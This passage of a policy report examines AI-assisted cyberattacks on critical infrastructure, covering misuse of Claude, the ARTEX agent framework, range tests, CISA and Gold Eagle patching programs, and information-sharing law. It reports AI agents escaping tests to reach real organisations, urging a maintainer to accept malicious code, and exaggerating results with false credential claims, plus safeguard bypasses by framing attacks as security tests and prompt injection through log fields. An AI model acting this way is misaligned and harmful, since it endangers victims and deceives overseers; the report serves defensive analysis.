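In November 2025, Anthropic published an early detailed account of an attack run largely by AI. The attack was an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login credentials that didn't work. Some plans in the Frenos study contain much the same error, because they assume access the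 attacker didn't have.

As the developer, Anthropic could read the attackers' prompts and the model's replies, which no victim could do. But it saw only the part of the campaign that went through Claude, and its public account didn't explain which defences had stopped the attackers at most of the targets. The same limit applies to its later study of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covers only users Anthropic caught on its own models, so it leaves out anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers.

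In January 2026, attackers used Claude against a water utility in Mexico. According to Yeni Şafak, the model helped them identify the interfaces that staff used to monitor the system, but they failed to break into the operational controls. Their failure is encouraging, and superficially similar to the early failures in Cooling Tower. But the account doesn't explain what stopped the attackers, so another water company can't copy the defence that worked, if there was one. The attack also happened three months before AISI first saw a model complete The Last Ones, so the same attackers might get further with a newer model.

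Attackers may not need to cross an office network to reach industrial equipment. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens industrial controllers. SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quoted a security executive who said that attackers choose these controllers because they are common and often reachable from the internet. The Cooling Tower range may be harder than the real world in this respect, because an agent that would get stuck in its office network could still endanger a utility whose controller is exposed to the internet.

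#### ARTEX

The most detailed field evidence concerns ARTEX, software that directs AI agents to test a network's security. A developer put it online in July 2026 and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that the FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and spies had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies, hospitals and others.

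Some of the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, while the fastest Zero Energy run took more than five. The attackers may have had an easier target rather than a better agent. International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that three hours was the time in the fastest cases, not the average, and that the South Korean financial institutions among the victims lacked basic protections such as multi-factor authentication.

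The FBI also used an analysis of attacker-controlled ARTEX installations to see which models the attackers were using. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when users described an attack as a security test.

This makes it harder to predict attacks from range scores. In July, AISI found that another DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, got less far in The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already well behind the best models. But a run with V4-Pro cost about $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI didn't include the Flash models in that comparison, and models may perform better with ARTEX than with AISI's software. Still, an attacker who can choose among thousands of poorly protected companies may prefer a cheap model, even if it usually fails and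 an expensive one would usually succeed.

Two security companies have published figures that allow a rough estimate of how often such attacks fail. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports both:

- Attackers who had compromised a backup service from the software maker ConnectWise tried to get into the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. Huntress found at least 162 compromised, or about 7%.
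- A Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4.5%.

Both percentages are uncertain because investigators may have missed some victims, and sources also appear to disagree about the second. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* cites CrowdStrike as saying that the same group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The two accounts may cover different periods or define a breach differently, but if both referred to the same 200 organisations, the success rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 70%. The article also says that the ConnectWise attack gave access to all 2,250 customers, whereas the other accounts describe only attempts.

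If the lower figures are right, most targets withstood the attack, which is useful for a single operator to know. But the attackers in the ConnectWise case still had at least 162 victims. A government worried about total damage should therefore care about an agent's success rate against each organisation and also about how many organisations it can attack at once, which a range with a single network doesn't measure.

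#### CISA's alert

CISA followed on 30 November with an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", a category that includes ARTEX. According to MeriTalk, CISA had responded to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure operators. It gave no number and didn't identify the federal agencies affected. CISA presumably knows a lot about the defences of the victims it helped, but is less likely to hear about attacks that failed or nobody noticed.

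CISA said in the alert that the frameworks make attacks faster, increase the number of targets, and let attackers try more routes, but don't change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. So the incidents CISA has seen resemble The Last Ones, where an agent works through familiar weaknesses, more than Zero Energy, where the agents did original research. Zero Energy may predict attacks in 2027 well, but there is little public evidence yet of attackers using agents for such research.

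Real attackers don't seem to need much stealth either. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Ireland's national cyber security centre as saying that these tools currently favour speed and are likely to run into decoys set up to catch intruders. This fits with Irregular's flat scores for evasion, but it also makes those scores less reassuring, because an intruder who steals data within minutes may not care about setting off an alarm.

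Amazon has used such decoys to study the attackers. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's sensors captured records from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, and that these showed one campaign stealing access keys for AI models and using them to pay for its search for more keys. A decoy can record attacks that no victim would have reported. But it is meant to be attacked, so it can't show how often the same agents fail against a company that is trying to keep them out.

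#### How many attacks there have been

Counts of incidents depend heavily on who is counting and what they include. Tenable, which sells security software, lists seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026 in *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, including both attacks and cases in which an agent escaped from a test. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them using ARTEX. An operator could not tell from Tenable's count of incidents and iAfrica's count of organisations whether attacks had increased.

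Evaluators have also produced some field evidence by accident. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three incidents in which models had got into real organisations. These figures don't give a meaningful success rate, because the runs were supposed to have no connection to real networks. In AISI's own incident, advanced agents tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. This is only one case, but it shows that a person can stop such an attack, and Zero Energy had no people in it who could have done so.

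### The missing link

Tests and field reports differ on almost every point that would matter for a comparison:

| | Tests on ranges | Reports of real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Evaluators build one network and give it to every model | Attackers look for weak targets |
| Attempts | Evaluators count every run, including failures | Usually unknown, because many failures go unnoticed |
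| Model | The exact version | Often unknown, or several at once |
| Defences | Fully documented, but with no people responding | Real staff and tools, rarely described in public |
| Human help for the agent | None after the start, in AISI's ranges | Varies, and is hard to establish |
| Time | Recorded for every run | Often only the fastest cases |
| Result | A set goal, such as recovering a password | Stolen data, disruption or extortion |

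No public dataset appears to pair models' test scores with the same models' results against defended real networks. Without one, nobody can tell whether an agent that completes The Last Ones in 60% of runs is twice as dangerous to a hospital as one that completes it in 30%, or whether it is more dangerous at all.

If an agent can carry out a sequence of steps on a simulated network, it probably has the skill to do the same on a real network that has the same weaknesses and that nobody is monitoring. That is enough to justify fixing the weaknesses, but not to calculate how many utilities will suffer a successful attack next year.

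#### Ranges with live defenders

Adding human defenders to the range would give better evidence. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. Organisers of exercises for human defenders already have much of what this would need. SANS Institute says the environment it built for Locked Shields, a NATO exercise, has nearly 70 physical industrial control devices and 100 virtual machines. SUTD's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) describes attacking teams competing in Singapore on working models of water treatment, water distribution and power systems.

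An agent could enter such an exercise as one more attacking team, and the organisers could compare it with human teams that face the same defenders for the same number of hours. This measure would be more familiar to operators than a percentage. A security manager who has seen what professional testers can do to her network would learn more from "about as good as a professional team" than from "3 of 10 runs". The result would probably make the defenders look better than they are, though, because people in an exercise know that an attack is coming, while the staff of a real utility may not even be at work when one starts.

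#### Tests at volunteer operators

The more direct method is to let an agent attack a real organisation that has agreed to it. CISA's red teams already do this with human attackers, at the operator's request. If an agent were the attacker, the operator would want a person who can stop the test at any moment, and would either keep the agent away from the OT network or give it a copy of that network to attack. The recent accidents during testing are a good reason to insist on both precautions.

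AISI has taken a small step in this direction. In a two-week exercise, it had several models search a staging version of its own research platform for wrong settings, and it found and fixed several real problems (the British government has run a similar trial on its own code). However, the models were helping the owner find weaknesses and didn't have to get past a security team.

Tests on the networks of a small number of volunteer operators would give only a rough estimate of how often agents succeed. If an agent got into 5 of 20 networks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 9% to 49%. That range assumes the 20 networks were typical, but operators that volunteer may be more confident in their security than most.

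It would be easier to test whether range scores rank models correctly. Evaluators could send two models against each real network, one with a high range score and one with a low score. Networks that stop both or neither wouldn't help the comparison. Suppose exactly six networks let in only one of the two, and it was the higher-scoring model every time. If range scores were unrelated to success on real networks, that would happen only about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). The evaluators would have to restore each network between attacks and vary which model went first, because a security team that has just caught one agent will be looking for the next.

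They could then publish each model's score on the simulated network with the starting access, the main defences, the time of the first serious alert and the outcome, without naming the operators.

#### Joining the records of real attacks

Investigators could also learn more from attacks that have already happened. After an attack with a commercial model, the developer may have the agent's instructions and replies, while the victim has the logs from its own machines. Investigators could combine these records to find which step of the attack failed and which defence stopped it, including at organisations where the attackers never got in. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 would have been much more useful to other operators if someone had been able to add the targets' logs.

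This wouldn't work in the same way for open-weight models, because no developer holds a record of what the models did. Investigators would need the attacker's own installation. They have already analysed some ARTEX installations, and researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November. Attackers who leave their control panels exposed may be less careful than other attackers, so even a large collection of their records would probably make agents look somewhat less capable than they are.

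## Whether defenders can act on what they are sent in time

Even if range results predict real attacks, an operator benefits only if it can change something before an attack. Much of what developers now send concerns software flaws, and the people who fix them are already behind. By November, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Organisations are also struggling to install the fixes. Tenable cites Verizon's annual study of breaches, which found that organisations had fully fixed a smaller share of vulnerabilities in 2025 than the 38% of the year before.

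More information can help, mainly by changing what people repair first. Suppose an electricity company knows of 100 flaws in its control systems and has time to fix 20 at its next shutdown. Attackers will eventually use five of them, but the company doesn't know which. If it picks at random, it will fix one of the five on average. If it then learns of another 100 flaws, five of them also dangerous, it still has time for only 20 repairs, and picking at random will still fix only one dangerous flaw on average. But if a test result helps it choose 20 repairs that include four of the original five, it fixes four dangerous flaws with the same amount of work.

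### Why industrial repairs are slow

To patch an OT controller, the operator first has to find out whether it owns the affected version, which can be hard if a contractor installed the equipment 20 years ago. The manufacturer has to confirm that the patch works with the rest of the control system. Engineers then test it on spare equipment, if they have any, and wait for a planned shutdown to install it. Before restarting, they check that the pump or turbine still behaves normally. A faulty patch can cause the same outage as an attack, so this caution is reasonable. Claroty, which sells security for industrial equipment, advises operators to weigh each fix against the needs of the business.

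Unsupported equipment may never get a patch. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that older operational systems may also be unable to support modern security controls. Small staffs cause further delay, because a water company's only technician may have to assess a new flaw while keeping the billing system running.

An operator that installs updates promptly can still be too late, because attackers may exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Cybersecurity Dive cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that patches came out an average of seven days after exploits. Operators need some other protection until the patch comes out.

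### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The US government's main attempt to speed up repairs is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 created. It launched on 14 July 2026. According to Mondaq, the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it, and AI developers and operators take part voluntarily. The government has published few details, but the process appears to go like this:

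1. Participants coordinate their scanning, so that several of them don't spend time searching the same program.
2. They submit the flaws that their AI models find.
3. Gold Eagle checks whether each flaw is real.
4. It merges duplicate reports, so that a software maker doesn't receive the same flaw five times.
5. It sends selected flaws to the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Coordinators there tell the software maker privately and work towards a fix.
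6. The government tells software makers, agencies and operators which fixes matter most, and helps to distribute them.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes the intake platform as separate from VINCE. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also distinguished the two, according to The Record. However, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone can submit a flaw to the program through VINCE. In its guidance, CISA tells people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE directly.

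Checking reports and merging duplicates could save maintainers a lot of time. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about false reports was probably a bit outdated, because organisations have become better at filtering them. He saw more value in the government telling people about flaws and what they can do about them. Chainguard runs its own coordination project, so it has an interest in how far the government's role extends. But the government could use its intelligence about attackers to help decide which flaws to fix first, and suggest other protection for industrial systems that nobody can patch.

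Gold Eagle may only change where reports wait. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon coordinators didn't have enough funding for analysts to handle a program of this size. According to the article, reports could wait weeks or months for review. Luta Security had already argued at the launch that identifying a flaw doesn't get it fixed. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the initiative coordinates repairs but doesn't direct companies to make them.

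The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking reports of flaws. It doesn't appear to have published how many reports have arrived, how many were duplicates or how many led to a fix. Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody would know whether the program helped.

Gold Eagle doesn't handle reports of attacks in progress, which still go through the existing channels. Nothing published about it mentions results on attack chains either, so a finding about badly stored passwords is as poor a fit for Gold Eagle as for the checklist in CISA's playbook. Some of the findings that operators could act on fastest therefore need another route. A utility could change a password in an afternoon, but it might have to wait for the next shutdown to fix a flaw in a workstation's software.

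### CISA's rules on what to patch first

For federal agencies, CISA has set the order of repairs itself. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, bases the deadline for each flaw on four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
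- Would the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports deadlines of 3 to 60 days for security updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* says that for the most dangerous flaws, agencies have three days to patch and must also check for signs of an intruder. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

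CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds civilian federal agencies but exempts national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, though agencies must review those contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, has told providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026. CISA can't impose the directive on a private hospital or power company, but according to AFCEA, the agency "strongly encouraged" infrastructure operators to follow it.

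CISA does much of this work for operators at no charge. It publishes its answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw, so a water company only has to work out whether its own system is exposed. Taking a system off the internet can also lengthen the deadline, which helps when equipment has to keep running until a shutdown. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* recommends similar criteria for open-source software: how severe the impact would be, how accessible the system is and how easy the flaw is to exploit.

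Tests of AI agents could help defenders judge whether an attack can be automated. If an agent repeatedly exploits a flaw without help, that is direct evidence that an attacker can automate every step. The catalogue of known attacks can't give this warning, because it lists only flaws that someone has already exploited.

Small operators would find the fastest deadlines much harder to meet. Under CISA's guidance, agencies have two hours after a flaw enters the catalogue to decide whether it belongs in the most urgent group, 24 hours to save evidence and install critical patches, and 72 hours to produce a report on any intrusion. If CISA lists a flaw on a Friday evening, a utility whose technician works office hours will have missed the first two deadlines by Monday.

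### A British trial on government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a 2026 trial under much easier conditions. The Centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the British government's technology department. For a month it ran weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws, with help from AISI and the NCSC. The code was already public, so the teams could give it to AI companies without a long security review.

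The teams built their own tools. One team ran each codebase through six AI agents, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions. In one case, an agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding a backup mechanism in place. Another team ran traditional scanners first, then had a model investigate the results and look for ways to combine several weaknesses into one attack. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for the model.

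Together they made 407 findings. One of the worst was in code behind an important digital service. Anyone could hide commands in a comment on a proposed change to the code, and an automated process would run them. An attacker might have used this to steal login secrets and alter the code. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time, which probably cost far more. The Centre gives no false-alarm rate, and the 407 findings include some that departments already knew about and had protected against in other ways. In the team that used six agents, a person still checked every line of the results and dealt with the false positives. The Centre concluded that finding flaws is not the same as fixing them, and that agents produce possible flaws far faster than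 people can check them.

The government could fix these flaws quickly because it owned the code. A water company doesn't own the code in its controllers, so even with a perfect finding, it would have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix and then for a shutdown to install it. The Centre plans a second phase that includes closed code, which should show how much of the speed came from working on public code.

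### How much warning operators might get

One way to estimate how long operators have to act is to estimate when an open-weight model will match the closed model that was tested. In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On AISI's cyber ranges, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The ranges are closer to the attacks operators fear, but AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

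Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber skill to estimate a gap of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research put the gap at about 5.7 months. The gap may not last, since AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

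Suppose testers send operators a result 30 days before a closed model's release, which is roughly the head start that government can get under the executive order. If an open-weight model catches up four to seven months after the release, operators have about five to eight months. But attackers may not need an open-weight model:

| How attackers get the capability | Time after the warning |
|---|---|
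| An open-weight model that is seven months behind | About 8 months |
| An open-weight model that is four months behind | About 5 months |
| Misuse of the closed model from its release day | About 1 month |
| Theft of the closed model before release | Less than 1 month, or none |

Attackers have already misused closed models, as the GTG-1002 group did with Claude. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) report that the attackers in the Mexican water case combined Claude with OpenAI's models. Splitting an attack across models makes misuse harder to catch, because each developer sees only part of it. A stolen model would have no monitoring. Safeguards on a closed model may still stop or slow many attackers, so one month is a pessimistic estimate for most of them.

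Zero Energy gave defenders less warning time than they had in the example. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, but AISI didn't publish its result until 1 December. If open-weight models trail by the usual gap, one could match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027, one to four months after publication. Operators may have longer if open-weight developers struggle to repeat the latest jumps in capability.

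Under CIP-007, a mandatory standard for the North American electricity grid, utilities must assess new security patches for their more important control systems at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install each patch that applies or write a plan to reduce the risk in some other way. Together these deadlines allow 70 days, well within the five to eight months of warning, but a utility can meet the standard with a plan and install the patch much later.

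The odds are worse for equipment that can be patched only during a shutdown. American nuclear power stations typically shut down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months. If a warning comes at a random point in an 18-month cycle, the chance that the next refuelling starts within five months is 28%, and within eight months it is 44%. With a 24-month cycle, the chances are 21% and 33%. The manufacturer would also need to have the patch ready early enough for engineers to test it first. Replacing old equipment usually takes even longer, because the company has to find the money and order the parts before it can install them during a shutdown.

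An operator also cannot treat the warning as a single deadline. Lyptus found that the length of task AI models can complete in its cyber tests has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, and it estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by the same amount of time. If both figures hold, by the time an open-weight model matches today's best closed model, the best closed model will handle tasks twice as long.

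### Protection that doesn't need a patch

An operator that can't repair a controller in time can still make it harder to reach and watch for attempts to reach it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that detection deserves priority. They cite research suggesting that even modest improvements in detection could make attackers much less likely to succeed.

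Suppose an attack takes ten steps and defenders have an independent 5% chance of noticing each one. The whole attack goes unnoticed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If their chance of noticing each step rises to 15%, it goes unnoticed only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). The real benefit would be smaller if the same blind spot hid several steps, or if nobody responded to the alarm.

One of their proposals is the agent honeypot, a decoy that attracts attacking agents and records what they do. A power company could place a fake engineering workstation next to its real ones. Staff have no reason to log in to it, so almost any login attempt is worth investigating, and the company doesn't have to touch its real equipment. Ireland's cyber security centre expects today's tools to run into decoys, so decoys should work well against them. Decoys may work less well later if, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues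 expect, agents vary their behaviour and blend in with legitimate agents on the network.

They also propose that agents dealing with critical infrastructure carry an ID, a credential that the operator can check cryptographically. An attacker's agent won't have one, so it will stand out if all legitimate agents do. The ID wouldn't reveal that a stranger had hijacked a legitimate agent, because the agent would still be using its own credential, but the operator could use it to identify which agent to shut off.

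AI could also sort the alerts and pass on the few that need a person. This might be the only way a small hospital can afford to watch its network at night. But attackers can influence some of the text in a log, such as the username in a failed login, and could use it to plant instructions for the AI agent reading the alerts. The hospital should therefore let the agent raise an alert's priority but not delete the alert.

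The other two proposals, both about sharing, are a standard format for warnings about agents and an international exchange that would combine signals from AI developers, cloud companies and others. The exchange could help catch attacks spread across several models. All the proposals date from May 2026, and some need years of work on standards, so they won't help much against a model that arrives next spring.

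Utilities can divide their networks into separate segments now. In the test described by Zero Networks, segmentation stopped a model that had already stolen login credentials. A utility can put a barrier in front of an old controller without changing the controller. Where staff only need to read measurements, it can install a data diode, a device that lets data out of the industrial network but nothing in. Before blocking any connections, the utility has to find out which ones the equipment uses, since blocking the wrong one could stop the pumps.

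Small operators can share security staff they couldn't afford alone. Keeping one analyst on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires about five people working 40-hour weeks once holidays are included. Few rural water companies could hire five analysts, but 20 companies sharing them would each pay for a quarter of a job. Some public help also exists. Mondaq reports that California announced a program in August to help detect flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure.

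A shared service needs advance permission to act during an attack. If an analyst sees an intruding agent at 3 a.m. but has to wait for a manager to wake up, the agent may reach the control room first. Each company should agree with the service on which machines the analyst may disconnect and which ones the company can't run without. The service is also an attractive target, as the attack on ConnectWise's backup customers showed. A company can limit that danger by letting the analysts isolate its office computers but not send commands to its pumps.

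## Whether companies will share without legal protection or a legal duty

Operators of critical infrastructure can't prepare for the attacks found in AI tests unless someone tells them the results, and the people who run the tests can mostly keep those results to themselves. Industry groups say companies hold back because they fear lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulators, and the groups want Congress to remove those risks. Advocates of a legal duty to share think that without one, companies will report late or not at all.

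Companies have some reason to fear that what they share will be used against them. Mary Alexander Myers, a lawyer at Jones Day quoted in Global Finance, said companies should assume that regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever they share. Suppose a power company tells its ISAC that an agent spent nine days in its network before anyone noticed. That detail would help other utilities set up their alarms, but also help a customer suing the company for negligence.

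### What the 2015 sharing law protects

Congress tried to address this problem in the 2015 sharing law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the federal government and each other. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe attacks and weaknesses, and "defensive measures", such as a rule that raises an alarm. A company may share them only for a cybersecurity purpose, and must first remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

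In return, courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the law's rules, and competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) also lists limits on releasing the information under freedom-of-information law and on regulators' use of it. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* notes that companies don't automatically lose legal privilege by sharing. The law also protects companies that monitor their own networks. Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law* says the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" removes the risk of lawsuits under wiretapping statutes.

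These protections cover the sharing of information but not the event a company reports. If a developer's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can still sue over the break-in. The law also leaves private contracts in force. Even if the law is renewed, an evaluator that has promised a developer confidentiality will still need the developer's permission to warn a utility about results the contract covers.

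### Whether a test result is a "cyber threat indicator"

The definition covers information necessary to describe or identify, among other things, a vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or of defeating a security control, and a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker. A vulnerability can lie in a procedure as well as in software, so a password left in a maintenance script qualifies, as does a coding error. Information can qualify even if no attack has happened.

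The table applies the definition to the four levels of detail. It is a reading of the text, not a ruling by a court or agency:

| Level of detail | Closest wording in the law | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | "Any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat" | Doubtful, because a success rate identifies neither a method nor a weakness |
| Test conditions | None that fits them alone | Doubtful, except where readers need them to understand a method |
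| Run record | A method of defeating a control or exploiting a vulnerability | Probably, for the steps that describe the method; less clearly for routes the agent abandoned |
| Specific flaws | A security vulnerability | Yes |

The weak legal protection for headline results doesn't matter much when a developer publishes them anyway. It could matter if a developer wanted to tell an ISAC, before launch, that its safeguards had failed more often than expected. The law clearly covers the method that got past the safeguards and a rule for detecting it, so the developer could reduce the doubt about whether the failure rate is protected by sending all three together.

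Hijacked agents are hard to fit into the existing legal definitions. An email that makes an agent forward patient records resembles a way of tricking a legitimate user, but Congress was presumably thinking of people when it wrote the definitions in 2015. The email could also count as a method of defeating a security control, if the agent's instructions are a control. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could argue the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but that he would still like Congress to update them.

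Companies face similar doubts when they send flaws found by AI to Gold Eagle. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's guide to the new programs, tells companies to consider how each program handles liability and confidentiality before they volunteer.

### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress has let the law lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The extension that President Trump signed on 3 February applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That helped companies that had shared information during the gaps, but it couldn't undo any decision to withhold a warning on a lawyer's advice.

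The February extension ran to 30 September. A stopgap funding bill then extended the law to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

The House has passed an extension through 2035 as Section 1706 of the annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk, the section would also define AI and critical infrastructure in the statute and require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time. A definition of AI wouldn't by itself settle whether a success rate counts as an indicator. The Senate hasn't started debating its own version of the bill, because a procedural vote failed 50–46 on 14 July over unrelated disputes about Iran and military spending.

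Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, is another obstacle. He told Roll Call that he would support a long-term extension only if it included an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats won both chambers in November, so his committee will soon have a new chair. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* identifies the next chair as Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension with no other changes, so a long renewal may be easier in 2027 than before 11 December. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain, so the law may need another stopgap first.

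#### Did the lapses stop anyone from sharing?

Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing after the legal protection disappeared, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. His observation suggests that the protection may matter less than industry groups say. The 35 business associations that wrote to Congress on 1 November argue that how quickly defenders share depends on the legal certainty the law provides, but MeriTalk's account of their letter includes no figures on sharing that companies delayed or abandoned.

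Daniel's observation is the better evidence, because his members routinely share threat information. But they had joined, signed agreements and satisfied their lawyers years before the first lapse. A six-week gap that everyone expected Congress to close also can't show what a permanent loss of legal protection would do. The think tank CNAS (2026) considers it essential to bring AI developers into these arrangements. Most of them are newcomers, which puts them in the group that Daniel thinks may have been discouraged. Protection may therefore matter more for AI test results than the experience of established members suggests.

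### The council that lost its protections

Even when it is in force, the 2015 law does not cover some useful conversations. Utilities planning for an attack might discuss how long they could operate without a certain supplier, but that information is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave government and industry a protected forum for such talks until the Department of Homeland Security dismantled it in 2025.

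ANCHOR-CI replaced it about 15 months later. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits the liability protections that let executives discuss incidents as a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had counted on those protections to discuss their vulnerabilities candidly.

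Members can still share information about a specific flaw under the 2015 law. But suppose officials present a test in which an agent got into a hospital network through its laboratory equipment. The officials would want to know how many hospitals could disconnect that equipment, and for how long. A hospital executive might not want to answer in front of competitors and officials, so the government would learn less about whether its advice was practical.

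### What GAO's experts reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, based *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) on published research, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. Several of the experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI, so even a company that wants to share a test result has no agreed way to present it.

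According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts told GAO that uncertainty over liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools. They also said the 2015 law, which predates generative AI, made AI-specific threats difficult to report. GAO includes long-term liability protection among 16 policy options, which it does not present as recommendations.

GAO had already found in 2025 that the 2015 law helped sharing. Neither finding shows how much information companies withhold, and unsent reports would be hard to count. GAO could ask the ISACs how often members' lawyers delay a report or remove details from it.

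A second GAO report, released on 18 November, shows how a government tester handled its own sensitive results. Investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in under 12 hours of testing each. They used two of the four in a scenario about attacking the electrical grid, and judged the plans they assembled largely viable. MeriTalk reported that GAO withheld its methods and didn't say in its detailed findings which platform had done what. GAO finished the report on 16 October, 33 days before its release. Grid operators can learn from the report that AI models can help produce usable attack plans, but not which weaknesses the plans relied on, and MeriTalk's account mentions no separate briefing for them.

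### The record of voluntary reporting

Several AI agents got out of their tests or training in 2026 and reached real systems. These cases show how quickly organisations report when it is their own agent that has done the damage:

| Case | Event | Discovery by the tester | Notice to the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI in late July, with a technical report on 26 August |
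| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | July | – | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 2026 | – | 84 days after the event | – |
| Open-source project (agents tested by AISI) | July | – | – | After OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures |

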